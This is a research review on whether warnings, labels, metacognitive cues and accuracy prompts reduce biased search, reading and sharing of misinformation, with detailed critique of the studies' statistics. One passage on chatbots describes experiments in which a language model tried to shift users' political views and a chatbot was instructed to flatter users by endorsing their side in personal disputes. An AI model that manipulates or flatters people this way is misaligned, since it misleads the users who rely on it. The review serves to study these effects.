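Even the detailed alert left some of the effect in place. Alternating the results removed it, although people in those groups still changed their votes. Without an alert, 52 of the 400 people who saw alternating results switched to Miliband and 39 switched to Cameron, so the switches largely cancelled out. A search engine that can detect a slanted ranking well enough to warn about it could often correct the ranking instead, and would then have no need to rely on users noticing a banner. (Correcting it also means deciding which views deserve equal space, which is easier with two candidates than with most questions.)

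Epstein and colleagues asked people whether anything about the search results had bothered them, and counted them as aware of the bias if their answers contained words such as "biased" or "slanted". Without an alert, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest that they thought the candidate must be good if even the search engine favoured him. When the banner was shown, people who noticed the bias moved less than those who did not.

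These results do not establish that awareness protects people once they have been warned. With the detailed alert, aware people changed their views slightly more than the rest, and with the banner the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The figure of 67.9 per cent is based on roughly 65 people, who were not a random selection. People who search more carefully may be more likely both to notice a slant and to change their minds. The measure also misses anyone who noticed the bias but wasn't bothered by it.

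The detailed alert led people to click more on lower-ranked results and spend more time on them, particularly the sixteenth, where the results began to favour the other candidate. The banner alone had no clear effect on clicks but still reduced the shift in votes, so people may have read much the same articles and trusted them less. In Rieger's experiments, by contrast, clicks changed but there was no detectable difference in opinion. One likely reason is that Epstein's participants had no firm view of the two foreign politicians, whereas Rieger's had strong opinions from the start. Epstein and colleagues also used the most slanted results they could find, and regard their figures as an upper limit on the effect a ranking can have.

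A warning probably has to be specific to work. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ludolph and others on vaccination searches, in which a general warning about misleading information had little or no effect unless it came with clear facts.

### Labelling every result

The marks in the detailed alert resemble the stance labels that some search tools put on their results. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu and colleagues tested such labels on 203 people with strong opinions about atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property. One group saw plain results, another saw results labelled as against, neutral or in favour, and a third saw both the labels and the keywords behind them.

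They measured the diversity of a person's clicks with the Shannon index, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of clicks on each of the three kinds of result. The index is 0 if all the clicks go to one kind, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two, and 1.10, the maximum, if they are split evenly among all three. On pages with a balanced ranking, the average was 0.24 with plain results and more than 0.5 with labels. Explaining the labels made no detectable difference.

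The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The balanced pages had neutral results in the first four places, and people who saw no labels clicked on many of them, probably because they were at the top. People who saw labels clicked on fewer of these and more articles that took a side. Wu and colleagues count an article as neutral if it has no arguments or equally many on both sides, so a person who reads three even-handed overviews of school uniforms scores 0, while one who reads one polemic from each side scores 0.69. Opinions changed by about the same amount with and without labels.

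Cau and Tintarev followed this up with 257 people and rankings that leaned, slightly or heavily, against the participant's opinion. The index averaged 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without, but the p-value of .026 was above their threshold of .006. When they removed the 49 people (19 per cent) who had searched without opening anything, the labels had a significant effect. Wu and colleagues had left out such people from the start, so the two results are more alike than they first appear. But Cau and Tintarev decided on the removal after seeing the data, and they excluded people for something they did after seeing the page.

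They suspect that some of the 49 gave up because the results opposed their views. One participant objected that seeing so many results labelled "Against" could influence people before they had read anything. Others may have learned all they wanted from the summaries. Among those who did click, the labels led to fewer clicks on neutral results and more on results that agreed with the participant. When a page is slanted against a user, then, the labels help her find results she agrees with. This makes her reading more diverse, but designers worried about confirmation bias want users to read more of the opposing side.

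Outside search, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) found in *News Credibility Labels Have Limited Average Effects on News Diet Quality* that labels rating the credibility of news sources did not, on average, change whether people read low-quality ones. But the labels did appear to improve the quality of the news read by people who consumed the most misinformation.

### From search pages to chatbots

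Some later work has moved beyond the search page. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, combined search results with AI-generated podcasts on topics such as abortion and obesity. The 483 participants changed their attitudes more when the podcast came first. The study tested no warnings, but it suggests that the effect of a search page depends on what people have already heard. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) examined dialogue systems that present users with alternative views. Classifying those views more finely made no detectable difference to what users took away, though the study could have detected only a large effect.

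Other researchers have tested warnings on chatbots. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their views, and the warning gave them some protection. In one of the experiments, another group also learned the model's goal, much as Epstein's banner named the candidate the ranking favoured.

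Warnings did less against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people. Those who had been in a dispute with someone discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified. Above the chat, they saw either no message, a notice that the chatbot was not human, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The difference may be that people who learn a machine is trying to change their vote have a motive to resist it, but have much less reason to resist one that takes their side in a quarrel.

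## Do bias prompts improve people's judgements?

A bias prompt can affect users' awareness of their bias, the breadth of their research, their confidence and their accuracy, and it can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Suppose a tool tells the woman looking up homework that she has read only one side. She may realise that her reading is lopsided but do nothing about it. She may ask more varied questions or open other sources, and still misjudge what she finds. She may also finish more confident or less, whether or not her opinion is better founded than before. Many studies of bias prompts leave out accuracy, which is the hardest of the four outcomes to measure.

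### Awareness

One way to make people aware of a bias is to show them a record of what they have looked at. *Left, Right, and Gender* (Wall, Narechania and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 people recruited online in the US state of Georgia. Each person chose ten of 180 fictitious politicians for a committee that would review public opinion on the state's ban on abortion after six weeks. The politicians appeared as points on a chart, and hovering over a point showed details such as party, gender and age. In a separate task, the same people chose ten films to represent a collection of 180.

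Some participants saw the record as they worked. Points turned a darker blue the more often a participant looked at them, and a side panel compared the politicians she had examined with the full set. She might see, for example, that women made up half of those she had examined but only 32 per cent of the set. Other participants saw this comparison only in a summary after choosing their ten politicians, and could then revise their choices. A control group saw the summary once its choices were final.

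Wall and colleagues measured awareness by asking people whether their own record surprised them. In the politics task, the control group reported more surprise than the other groups about the characteristics it had focused on most. They take this as evidence that the display had made the other groups more aware. The difference was smaller for films. But people who saw only the summary before revising, like the control group, were seeing their record for that task for the first time when they answered. The display could not have informed them in advance, so something else must explain why they were less surprised.

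Surprise is hard to interpret, because someone who isn't surprised may have known about her bias all along or may not care about it. In an earlier laboratory study, the same team treated people's surprise at the summary as a sign that it was making them more aware. The clearest evidence of awareness is a single laboratory case, in which a participant who had picked ten Democrats saw her record, realised that she had forgotten to turn off a filter, and changed the committee to six Democrats and four Republicans.

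Two later tools apply the idea to selecting candidates. *BiasEye* (2024) reports that a system for screening application materials raised awareness of bias among 20 participants, compared with a version without the bias features. In *rutaBAGA* (2025), Da, Bu and colleagues had 75 people rate 12 invented university applications from 1 to 100. A summary page then showed them how much time they had spent on applicants of each gender and race, and what ratings they had given.

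Most participants were not very surprised by the summary page. On a scale from 1 to 5, their surprise averaged 1.9 for the time they had spent on applicants and 1.7 for the ratings they had given. There may not have been much to discover, because ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. Participants had, however, spent less time on women than on men. One reviewer learned that they had given white applicants more time and higher scores, and wrote, "I was not conscious that I was doing this". All 75 participants saw the summary page, so the study cannot show how many would have reconsidered their ratings without it.

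### Breadth of inquiry

Metacognitive cues ask people to examine their own thinking, in order to change what they do next. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, tested them on 40 students who spent up to 25 minutes researching how AI affects education. The students used Perplexity, a search tool that answers questions in prose and cites its sources. Half also received cues, which a researcher watching by video sent by hand, following set rules. For example, if a student seemed to be concentrating on one viewpoint, the researcher asked which perspectives they might be missing.

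Students who received cues covered an average of 4.9 topics, compared with 2.6 for those who didn't (p = .006). They also opened more sources, an average of 3.75 compared with 2.75, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .144). Six of the 20 students without cues stopped within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 who had them.

Advantages and disadvantages count as separate topics, so a student who responded to the cue by asking Perplexity for disadvantages immediately scored higher. Several students did this, and one said she had written only about benefits because Perplexity had given her nothing else. This is an improvement, but a student can ask for the other side without thinking much about it. One student, when cued to summarise what they had learned, got a summary from Perplexity and reworded it.

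Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCues*, automated the cues. Their tool combines an AI search assistant with a notepad and displays the cues below the notes. The first cue appears at the start and helps users decide what they want from the answers. Another follows the first query and prompts them to compare the answer with what they expected. After three minutes, a cue encourages them to look at the sources. A new cue is then due every two and a half minutes. These cover, in turn, adding their own ideas to the notes, asking follow-up questions and considering other perspectives, and then the cycle returns to sources.

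Most of these later cues come in two prewritten versions. The tool suggests reading an answer's sources to users who haven't opened them, and praises those who have. For notes and follow-up questions, a language model decides which version fits. The cue about other perspectives has only one version, so users get it even if they have already considered every side. To avoid interrupting, the tool waits until the user has been idle for three seconds, though it normally waits no more than a minute. It never estimates the user's opinion or checks whether she is favouring it.

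The trial had 146 participants, all in the United States and with at least some college education. Each researched one of two questions, whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music during school exams. About half used MetaCues, and the rest used the same tool without cues.

Singh and colleagues measured how varied each person's queries were. A language model turned each query into a list of 384 numbers, which define an arrow whose direction represents the query's meaning. The score is the average distance between a person's queries and the average direction of those queries, where distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Identical queries score 0. Two unrelated queries at right angles are each 45 degrees from their average, so they score 1 − cos 45°, or 0.29.

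On music, people with cues scored 0.34 and people without them 0.28 (p = .045). On social media, the more controversial topic, the scores were 0.26 and 0.23, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .27). The number of sources people opened did not differ significantly on either topic and was between 2.5 and 2.8 in all four groups.

Part of the difference on music may come from the number of queries rather than their variety, because the score rises as people ask more. Four unrelated queries score 0.5, compared with 0.29 for two. On music, people with cues made roughly nine queries and people without them roughly six. With no change in how similar the queries were to one another, that increase alone would have raised the score from 0.28 to about 0.30. (For *n* queries with an average pairwise cosine of *r*, the score is 1 − √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*). With *r* = 0.42, this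 gives 0.28 for six queries and 0.30 for nine.) The p-value is also only just below .05, in a trial with many other measures.

Singh and colleagues suggest that cues may work better on topics people know less about and have weaker opinions on. The trial doesn't establish this, because the difference between the two effects (0.06 and 0.03) is small enough to be due to chance. If they are right, cues would do less to reduce confirmation bias in people with firm opinions, who most need to look further.

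### Confidence

People who used MetaCues were more confident in their final opinions, regardless of topic (p = .035). Singh and colleagues suggest that these users felt better informed because they had engaged more deeply with the material, but note that confidence does not show how much people learned.

Greater confidence is good only if it matches greater accuracy. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, and gets 70 right, is well calibrated. If she still gets 70 right after a prompt makes her 80 per cent sure, the prompt has made her judgement worse. A good prompt should sometimes lower confidence, because people who discover that they have overlooked something have a reason to be less sure. The cues could also have raised confidence by flattering people, since some of them congratulated users on their research. There is no agreed answer on whether to ban social media,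 so nobody's confidence can be checked against one. Singh and colleagues tested what people had learned, but left the analysis of the results for later work.

In another experiment, online research did make people more confident in wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how well people can check an AI system that may know more than they do. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants chose between two answers and stated how likely each was. They then read an answer by the language model GPT-4, researched it online for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities. They knew the AI was usually right, but not always.

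Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. An answer can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion, so checking the easy ones may reassure people without helping them judge the conclusion.

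### Accuracy

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, to help them with the checking. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two words that the choice depended on. The lists did not help, as participants who had them answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly and the others 74 per cent (p = .19). Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly worse, but this difference disappeared among the later 39, who earned a bonus for each correct answer.

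The AI had written the lists, and experts thought only about 40 per cent of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Better questions might have worked. But the AI's answers were correct 75 per cent of the time, so people could have done as well by accepting them all without doing any research.

Recchia and colleagues' other experiment used an older method of countering confirmation bias, making people consider the opposite view. Its 192 participants each answered four questions alone, then answered them again after talking to an AI that was right about three of them. Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group ended with 73 per cent of answers correct, compared with 69 per cent for the other group, but did not improve significantly more.

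When the AI was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who had not (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned to test this, so the result is exploratory and needs repeating. It also shows why a prompt can work as intended but barely change overall accuracy. Suppose that reading both arguments makes people 12 points more accurate when the AI is wrong. Since the AI is wrong on only a quarter of the questions, they gain 3 points overall. If the arguments also make people 4 points less accurate on the other three quarters, they lose those 3 points.

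Recchia and colleagues did not find that kind of loss. But people who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, apparently because they were less willing to trust an AI that was usually right. The same trade-off applies to any prompt that makes people doubt their first opinion. Doubting her view of homework helps the woman if that view is wrong, but may leave her worse off if it is right.

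### Judgements without an answer key

Researchers often have no right answers to check people's decisions against. Wall and colleagues predicted that people who saw their own record would choose committees closer in make-up to the full set of politicians, which was 59 per cent Republican and 68 per cent male. They found no such effect. If anything, those people's committees were less representative by party than the control group's. People who saw the summary before revising made more changes to their committees, but not to their film choices.

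Wall and colleagues speculate that noticing unconscious biases may have led people to act more strongly on their conscious ones, but each group had only 11 to 14 people, too few to confirm this. A representative committee is also not necessarily better. One participant wanted mostly women because she thought only women could really comment on abortion, and another deliberately chose only Democrats. One may disagree with these choices, but they did not result from inattention, and the display gave the participants no reason to change their minds.

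The changes in Da and colleagues' admissions study are easier to judge, because they had made the applications of men and women, and of black and white applicants, about equally strong. After seeing the summary page, nine of the 75 reviewers changed 26 of the 900 ratings, raising 19 of them. One reviewer had rated men 19 points higher than women on average and ended up rating women 3 points higher. The new gap is more plausible, but the reviewer reached it mainly by lowering the men's average from about 84 to 64, and equal averages do not show that each applicant got a fair rating.

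Da and colleagues also followed a computer science department that used the tool to review 161 real applicants to its doctoral programme. Eleven reviewers rated applicants in the tool, but only five looked at its summary page. One of the five noticed having skipped the writing samples, went back to read them and revised some scores. Three reviewers changed their recommendations on a total of six applicants, and a member of the research team who sat on the committee made two of those changes. Time spent on an application was a poor sign of bias. For example, one professor had barely looked at an application because he knew the candidate and had written her a reference. According to *About rutaBAGA*, the developers removed the race-related features after the US Supreme Court ruled on affirmative action.

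*A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) used a task with right answers. Participants decided whom to admit to an imaginary honour society on the basis of grades, an interview score and a recommendation. Half of the applicants were better qualified by a fixed formula, and each application included an irrelevant photograph. This lets researchers measure bias, meaning a lower bar for attractive people, separately from noise, meaning how often someone confuses stronger and weaker applicants. A reviewer who tossed a coin would have no bias but would be right only half the time. A tool that only evens out the averages between groups could move people towards that result.

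Roy and colleagues tested 30 ways of reducing discrimination, submitted by other researchers, on more than 20,000 people. Four reduced discrimination, two of them by reducing both bias and noise. The most effective ones mostly gave people a concrete strategy for focusing on qualifications and ignoring information that could bias them. The task measured bias based on physical attractiveness, which the rules prohibited entries from mentioning explicitly. The results suggest that a prompt can help by telling people what to look at, although some very similar entries had different effects.

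### What 24 readers of hotel reviews can show

The CommSense plugin reminds readers to look at other comments when their selection becomes one-sided. It compares the comments a reader has marked as useful with all the comments on the same topic, and shows a reminder if the share of positive or negative ones differs by more than 20 percentage points. This rule is very sensitive at the start. If 60 per cent of the comments about a hotel's rooms are positive, the first comment the reader marks will trigger a reminder, because her share of positive comments is then either 0 or 100 per cent. Another reminder appears once she has seen 70 per cent of the comments on a topic, and suggests summing up and moving on to another topic.

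Ouyang and colleagues asked 24 people, recruited at a university, to judge one hotel from 574 real comments. Twelve used CommSense and the other 12 used an ordinary comment page with filters and a notepad. On seven-point scales, CommSense users found the task less mentally demanding (3.2 against 4.6) and rated the tool's functions more highly (6.2 against 4.5). Each participant then scored the other 23 people's written judgements for logic, completeness, reflection and use of evidence. Ouyang and colleagues report that CommSense users were more aware of bias and gave more comprehensive reasons, with better evidence.

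These scores measure how well people justified their opinions, as judged by the other participants, not whether the opinions were right. The tool also collects quotations for the user, which makes a well-supported answer easier to write. It pairs opposing comments and gives an overview of topics too, so the reminders may have contributed little to the result.

With 12 people per group, a study has the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. A study this small can easily miss a useful effect and is likely to overstate any effect it does detect. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people like the tool and find it easy to use, but weak evidence that it improves judgement, especially for other kinds of people and decisions.

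Researchers could use hotel reviews to test whether reminders about availability bias make judgements more accurate. A reader who remembers one vivid story about cockroaches may think that many guests complained about insects. Researchers could ask readers to estimate how many of the 574 comments mention insects, then compare the estimates with the true number. If a reminder brought the estimates closer to that number, it would have corrected the error and not just produced a better-written answer.

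The table lists the main results by outcome.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and colleagues | 50 | Awareness | Less surprise in the politics task among people shown their record, but the measure is ambiguous |
| Wall and colleagues | 50 | Decisions | Committees no more representative |
| Da and colleagues | 75 | Decisions | Nine people changed 26 of 900 ratings; no comparison group |
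| Singh, Guan and Rieh | 40 | Breadth | 4.9 topics with cues, 2.6 without; no significant difference in sources opened |
| Singh, Taneja and colleagues | 146 | Breadth | More varied queries on one topic of two; no significant difference in sources opened |
| Singh, Taneja and colleagues | 146 | Confidence | Higher with cues |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 24 | Quality of reasons | Better with the tool, as scored by other participants |
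| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | 192 | Accuracy | No significant overall gain; better when the AI was wrong |
| Recchia and colleagues, lists of questions | 106 | Accuracy | 73% with lists, 74% without |

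## Do reminders about accuracy work, and for how long?

An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that draws attention to whether content is true, without judging any particular item. In the most tested version, people say whether a single headline is accurate, then see other headlines and say how likely they would be to share each. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who developed the idea with colleagues, think people share false news partly because they aren't thinking about truth at that moment. Someone scrolling through a feed may be wondering whether a story is funny or will please her friends. If she also wants what she shares to be true, as most people say they do, a reminder lets her apply a standard she already holds.

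What people share often differs from what they believe. In one study, 16 per cent of Republicans said a false headline about the arrest of 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests was accurate, but about 51 per cent of a separate group of Republicans said they would consider sharing it. Inattention could explain this, but so could loyalty. Some partisans knowingly spread doubtful stories to help their own side, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). A reminder should help people who weren't thinking about accuracy, but not those who care more about their side winning.

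Unlike the warning on the homework page, an accuracy prompt implies nothing about the user's reasoning. A platform can show it to everyone without estimating their opinions or classifying what they read, so no one is wrongly accused of bias. Its purpose isn't always disclosed, though. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) followed the original experimenters in presenting the first headline as part of a pretest. Participants could hardly have guessed that the headline was there to influence them, so this version is not a transparent nudge by Hansen and Jespersen's criteria.

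### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is sharing discernment, which is a person's willingness to share true headlines minus her willingness to share false ones. Suppose she would share 40 of 100 true headlines and 35 of 100 false ones, so her discernment is 5 points. If a prompt reduces the number of false headlines she would share to 31 and leaves the true ones at 40, her discernment rises to 9. If it instead makes her share less of everything, say 30 true and 25 false, her discernment stays at 5.

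In 2022 Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to share false headlines was 34.1 without a prompt and 3.4 points lower with one, a relative drop of 10 per cent. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed. Discernment, the gap between the two, rose by 3.8 points, which is a 72 per cent increase because it started at only 5.3. On the six-point scale that most participants used, the drop for false headlines was about a sixth of one step.

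Pennycook and Rand included every experiment regardless of its result, which avoided the common problem of unsuccessful studies being left out. But pooling one group's experiments can't correct for any flaws they share. The improvement in discernment also varied considerably between experiments. It was larger among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, than in more representative samples, where it was still about 3 points.

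Other experiments by overlapping teams support this finding. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues tested 34,286 people and found that a prompt reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4 per cent. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* identifies several other prompts that work, so the effect doesn't depend on having people rate a headline first.

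### An independent replication

Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated an experiment from 2020 in which a prompt had nearly tripled discernment about COVID-19 headlines. They recruited 701 people, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original, and found no significant effect (p = .67). Under the rules of the replication programme, they then recruited another 882 people. Across all 1,583 participants, the prompt had a significant effect (p = .017), about half the size of the original.

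That p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the replication had two chances to succeed. If prompts did nothing, two chances at the .05 level would still produce a success about 8 times in 100, rather than 5. When Roozenbeek and colleagues compared average scores per person, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did not, which is weak evidence.

The replication also differed from the original in how the prompt improved discernment. In the 2020 study, the prompt made people more willing to share true headlines but no less willing to share false ones, although the experimenters had predicted a drop for false ones. In the replication, people became less willing to share false headlines, and the change for true ones was not significant. Discernment rises either way, but a platform that wants less misinformation in circulation needs people to become less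 willing to share false headlines, which is what most later experiments have found.

### Do prompts work on Republicans?

If party loyalty drives sharing, strong partisans should ignore accuracy reminders. Van der Linden, Jay Van Bavel, Steve Rathje and others argued in 2022 that reminders had little or no effect on American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand disagreed. The two sides then analysed the same data together in an adversarial collaboration, and Martel, Rathje and colleagues reported the results in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*.

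Researchers who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on the political right pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 people. They ran 70 versions of the analysis, which differed in matters such as how to measure partisanship and whom to exclude. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70, but in half of them the effect differed significantly by party. With the standard prompt, where people rate a single headline, the effect was stronger among Democrats. The results didn't fully support either side's original position. Prompts do work on Republicans, but probably less well than on Democrats, and the size of the gap depends on analytic choices about which reasonable researchers differ.

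All 70 versions use the same participants, so they are not 70 separate successes. Judging by the numbers, most of the experiments were also in the 2022 meta-analysis. The collaboration settled what those data show about partisanship, but it could not test whether the effect occurs outside surveys.

### Facebook and Twitter

Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, measured what people actually shared after seeing reminders in ads, rather than what they said in a survey they would share. A team at Meta ran the Facebook trial in early 2023 with 33 million American users. For half of them, it replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads over three weeks with accuracy prompts, such as tips for thinking critically or a nine-second video encouraging users to check for accuracy. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers,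 a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it.

The table shows the number of people per 100,000 who shared any misinformation. "Recent sharers" are the 6.5 per cent of users who had shared some in the week before the trial.

| | Ordinary ads | Accuracy prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, first hour | 213 | 209 | 4 fewer |
| Recent sharers, first hour | 2,190 | 2,133 | 57 fewer |
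| Recent sharers, three weeks | 72,531 | 72,506 | 25 fewer (not significant) |

Among users who had recently shared misinformation, the prompt reduced the number who did so in the next hour by 2.6 per cent. That reduction amounts to about 600 people in a group of roughly one million, or one in 1,750. The prompt had no detectable effect on other users. Lin and colleagues argue that small effects can still matter on a large platform, because a post that one person doesn't share never reaches the followers who might have passed it on.

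On Twitter, an academic team showed users about three accuracy prompts a day as video ads for at least eight days, using 50 different videos so that people would not start ignoring them. Among 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content, those in the prompt group retweeted 3.7 per cent less of it. Only about 60 per cent of that group saw any of the ads. For those who did, the estimated reduction was 6.3 per cent, after seeing more than 20 ads.

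There are reasons to be cautious about the Twitter result. In one of the three experiments, the team measured how often people used hashtags from a Canadian protest against COVID-19 policies. One of the hashtags they used to find participants was #trudeauresign, which is a demand and can't be false. When the team instead counted links to low-quality sites in all three experiments, the reduction was 2.4 per cent. They also detected no reduction in low-quality links as a proportion of what people retweeted.

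The third reason is that the figure of 75,763 leaves out a fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not shared low-quality links recently. Prompts had no significant effect on them. Combining all four experiments gives an estimated reduction of less than 1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance (p = .32). Lin and colleagues have a good argument for keeping the fourth separate, since people who weren't going to share misinformation can't share less of it, and the Facebook trial showed the same pattern. But a platform that showed prompts to everyone should expect a reduction closer to the combined figure.

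### How quickly the effect fades

The Facebook effect was detectable in the hour after the first prompt but not over the full three weeks. The longer measure is crude, because nearly three-quarters of recent sharers shared some misinformation in that time. Someone who skipped one false post because of a prompt but shared another a week later would still count as a sharer. However, counting posts instead of sharers did not show a clear effect either. Lin and colleagues conclude that a prompt probably does not work for much longer than the browsing session in which it appears.

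The effect may fade even sooner. In an exploratory analysis, Roozenbeek and colleagues found hints that it occurred mainly in the first few of their 30 headlines. In the eight experiments where Pennycook and Rand could check the order of headlines, the gain in discernment was 6.5 points over the first four headlines and 4.5 points over the rest, with no clear further decline. These experiments suggest that the effect weakens early and then lasts for at least 20 or 30 headlines, which people can get through in one sitting.

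Repeating the reminders seems to help. On Twitter, where ads kept showing users new reminders, the effect did not fade during the campaign. Nobody has shown that users learned to do without the reminders, and the team did not analyse what they shared after the ads stopped.

How much weight to give the Facebook result also depends on the choice of time window. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* (2025) describes two trials with 967,640 Twitter/X users that tested a video about emotional manipulation rather than an accuracy prompt. The video made no meaningful difference to what people shared, but the data were so noisy that analyses over one hour, six hours or a day could give different significant results, sometimes in opposite directions. An hour is a natural choice for a reminder that works by catching attention, but a similar result over two or three hours would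 make the Facebook finding more convincing.

A short-lived prompt is also less useful where misinformation is rare. If one post in 50 is false and the prompt works for five posts, the user has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a false post during that time. In most experiments, half of the headlines are false, so participants see one almost immediately.

Prompts can still work when false posts are scarce. In one test, 1,387 people scrolled through a mock feed in which 50, 20 or 12.5 per cent of the posts were false. Some first saw a reminder, which also said that most people value accuracy. The reminder improved discernment overall, with no sign that it worked less well when false posts were rarer. By the end of the feed with the fewest false posts, people who had seen the reminder shared about as many false posts as those who hadn't, but this fading could have been due to chance.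 In an earlier experiment with 12 false posts among 72, a prompt improved discernment only slightly and did not significantly reduce the sharing of false posts.

### Adding a label or a stronger message

A prompt encourages people to think about whether a post is true but doesn't help them find out. Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, tested prompts together with labels that told people whether a post was true or false. Participants in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong saw five true and five false posts, some of them labelled. Neither the prompts nor the labels had a direct effect on what people believed or were willing to share. But when a false post was labelled "False" and people had also seen a prompt, they believed it less and were less willing to share it. Perhaps the prompt made them take notice of the label. However,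 adding labels removes the main advantage of a prompt, which is that nobody has to decide which posts are false.

Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, tested a blunter message, telling people that misinformation was a serious problem and that they could make a difference by calling out fake news. Across three experiments, the message reduced willingness to share false posts by 0.20 points on a six-point scale. It also made people less willing to share true posts and harmless ones that no fact-checker had examined. An accuracy prompt, included in one of the experiments, did not reduce willingness to share false posts. But the average effect in Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis is equivalent to 0.17 points on the same scale, so the blunter message may be only slightly more effective than a typical accuracy prompt, while also discouraging people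 from sharing true news.

Porter and colleagues also mention a failed replication by Gavin and others. The American Psychological Association's statement similarly concludes that accuracy prompts improve discernment on average, but that the effect is small and some studies did not find it. Its seven authors include van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Van Bavel, who had all questioned the early claims. Most of this evidence concerns headlines and other text, so it may not apply to short videos. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) report that most research on misinformation interventions also focuses on text.

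### Does less sharing mean better reasoning?

The best evidence that prompts engage people's judgement comes from comparing their effects on different headlines. In 15 of their experiments, Pennycook and Rand also had other people's ratings of each headline's accuracy. Prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines these raters found least plausible, with a strong correlation (0.77). Roozenbeek and colleagues found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.57. After a prompt, people seem to hold back stories they would have doubted if asked about their accuracy.

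This also limits what a prompt can do about bias. Someone who reads "Homework makes children ill" and sincerely believes it will still believe it after a reminder to consider whether it is true. Confirmation bias affects which claims seem accurate in the first place, as the capital punishment experiment showed, and a prompt relies on the same biased judgement. Prompts also do little about headlines that mislead without being false. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. He had died, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine caused his death. The story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of that year.

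Researchers have seldom measured whether people think more after a prompt. In the Facebook trial, Meta asked some users whether they had thought about the accuracy of posts in the previous 14 days. Between 38 and 48 per cent of those who had seen ordinary ads said yes, and the prompts raised that share by 1 to 3 percentage points. But only about 2 per cent of users answer such surveys, and some who said yes may only have remembered an ad about accuracy.

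People might also share less because a prompt makes them worry about their reputation, or, in a survey, because they guess what the researchers want. They could then stop sharing implausible stories without examining any evidence, since those are the most embarrassing to share. If prompts mostly make people cautious, the argument that they respect people's autonomy by directing attention to evidence is weaker.

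Researchers would have to measure belief as well as sharing to tell these explanations apart. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review, points out that the two can diverge, and that tests of whether people can tell true from false miss much of how misinformation affects behaviour. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a trial of chatbots in three countries, measured belief, sharing and confidence separately because one can change without the others, though it did not test accuracy prompts.

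Older adults are better than younger adults at telling true headlines from false ones, yet they share more false news. If inattention is the reason, accuracy prompts should work especially well on them. Prompts did work better on older adults in Pennycook and Rand's experiments, but in the Facebook trial the effect on users over 65 did not differ significantly from the effect on other users.

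## Is it better to teach people about bias than to warn them?

A label on a search result helps, at best, with that search. The alternative is a boost, an intervention that builds a lasting skill people can use without the tool. A boost might teach the woman who is researching homework to look for the best case against her own view before she makes up her mind. Whether teaching is better than a warning depends on how well the lessons work and how many people will finish them.

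### How a boost differs from a nudge

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes nudges from boosts partly by what happens when the intervention stops. The intervention was probably a nudge if people return to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour lasts. An accuracy prompt is a nudge by this test, since its effect on Facebook probably lasted little longer than a browsing session. The test isn't perfect, because people who see a nudge every day can form a habit that continues after the nudge stops.

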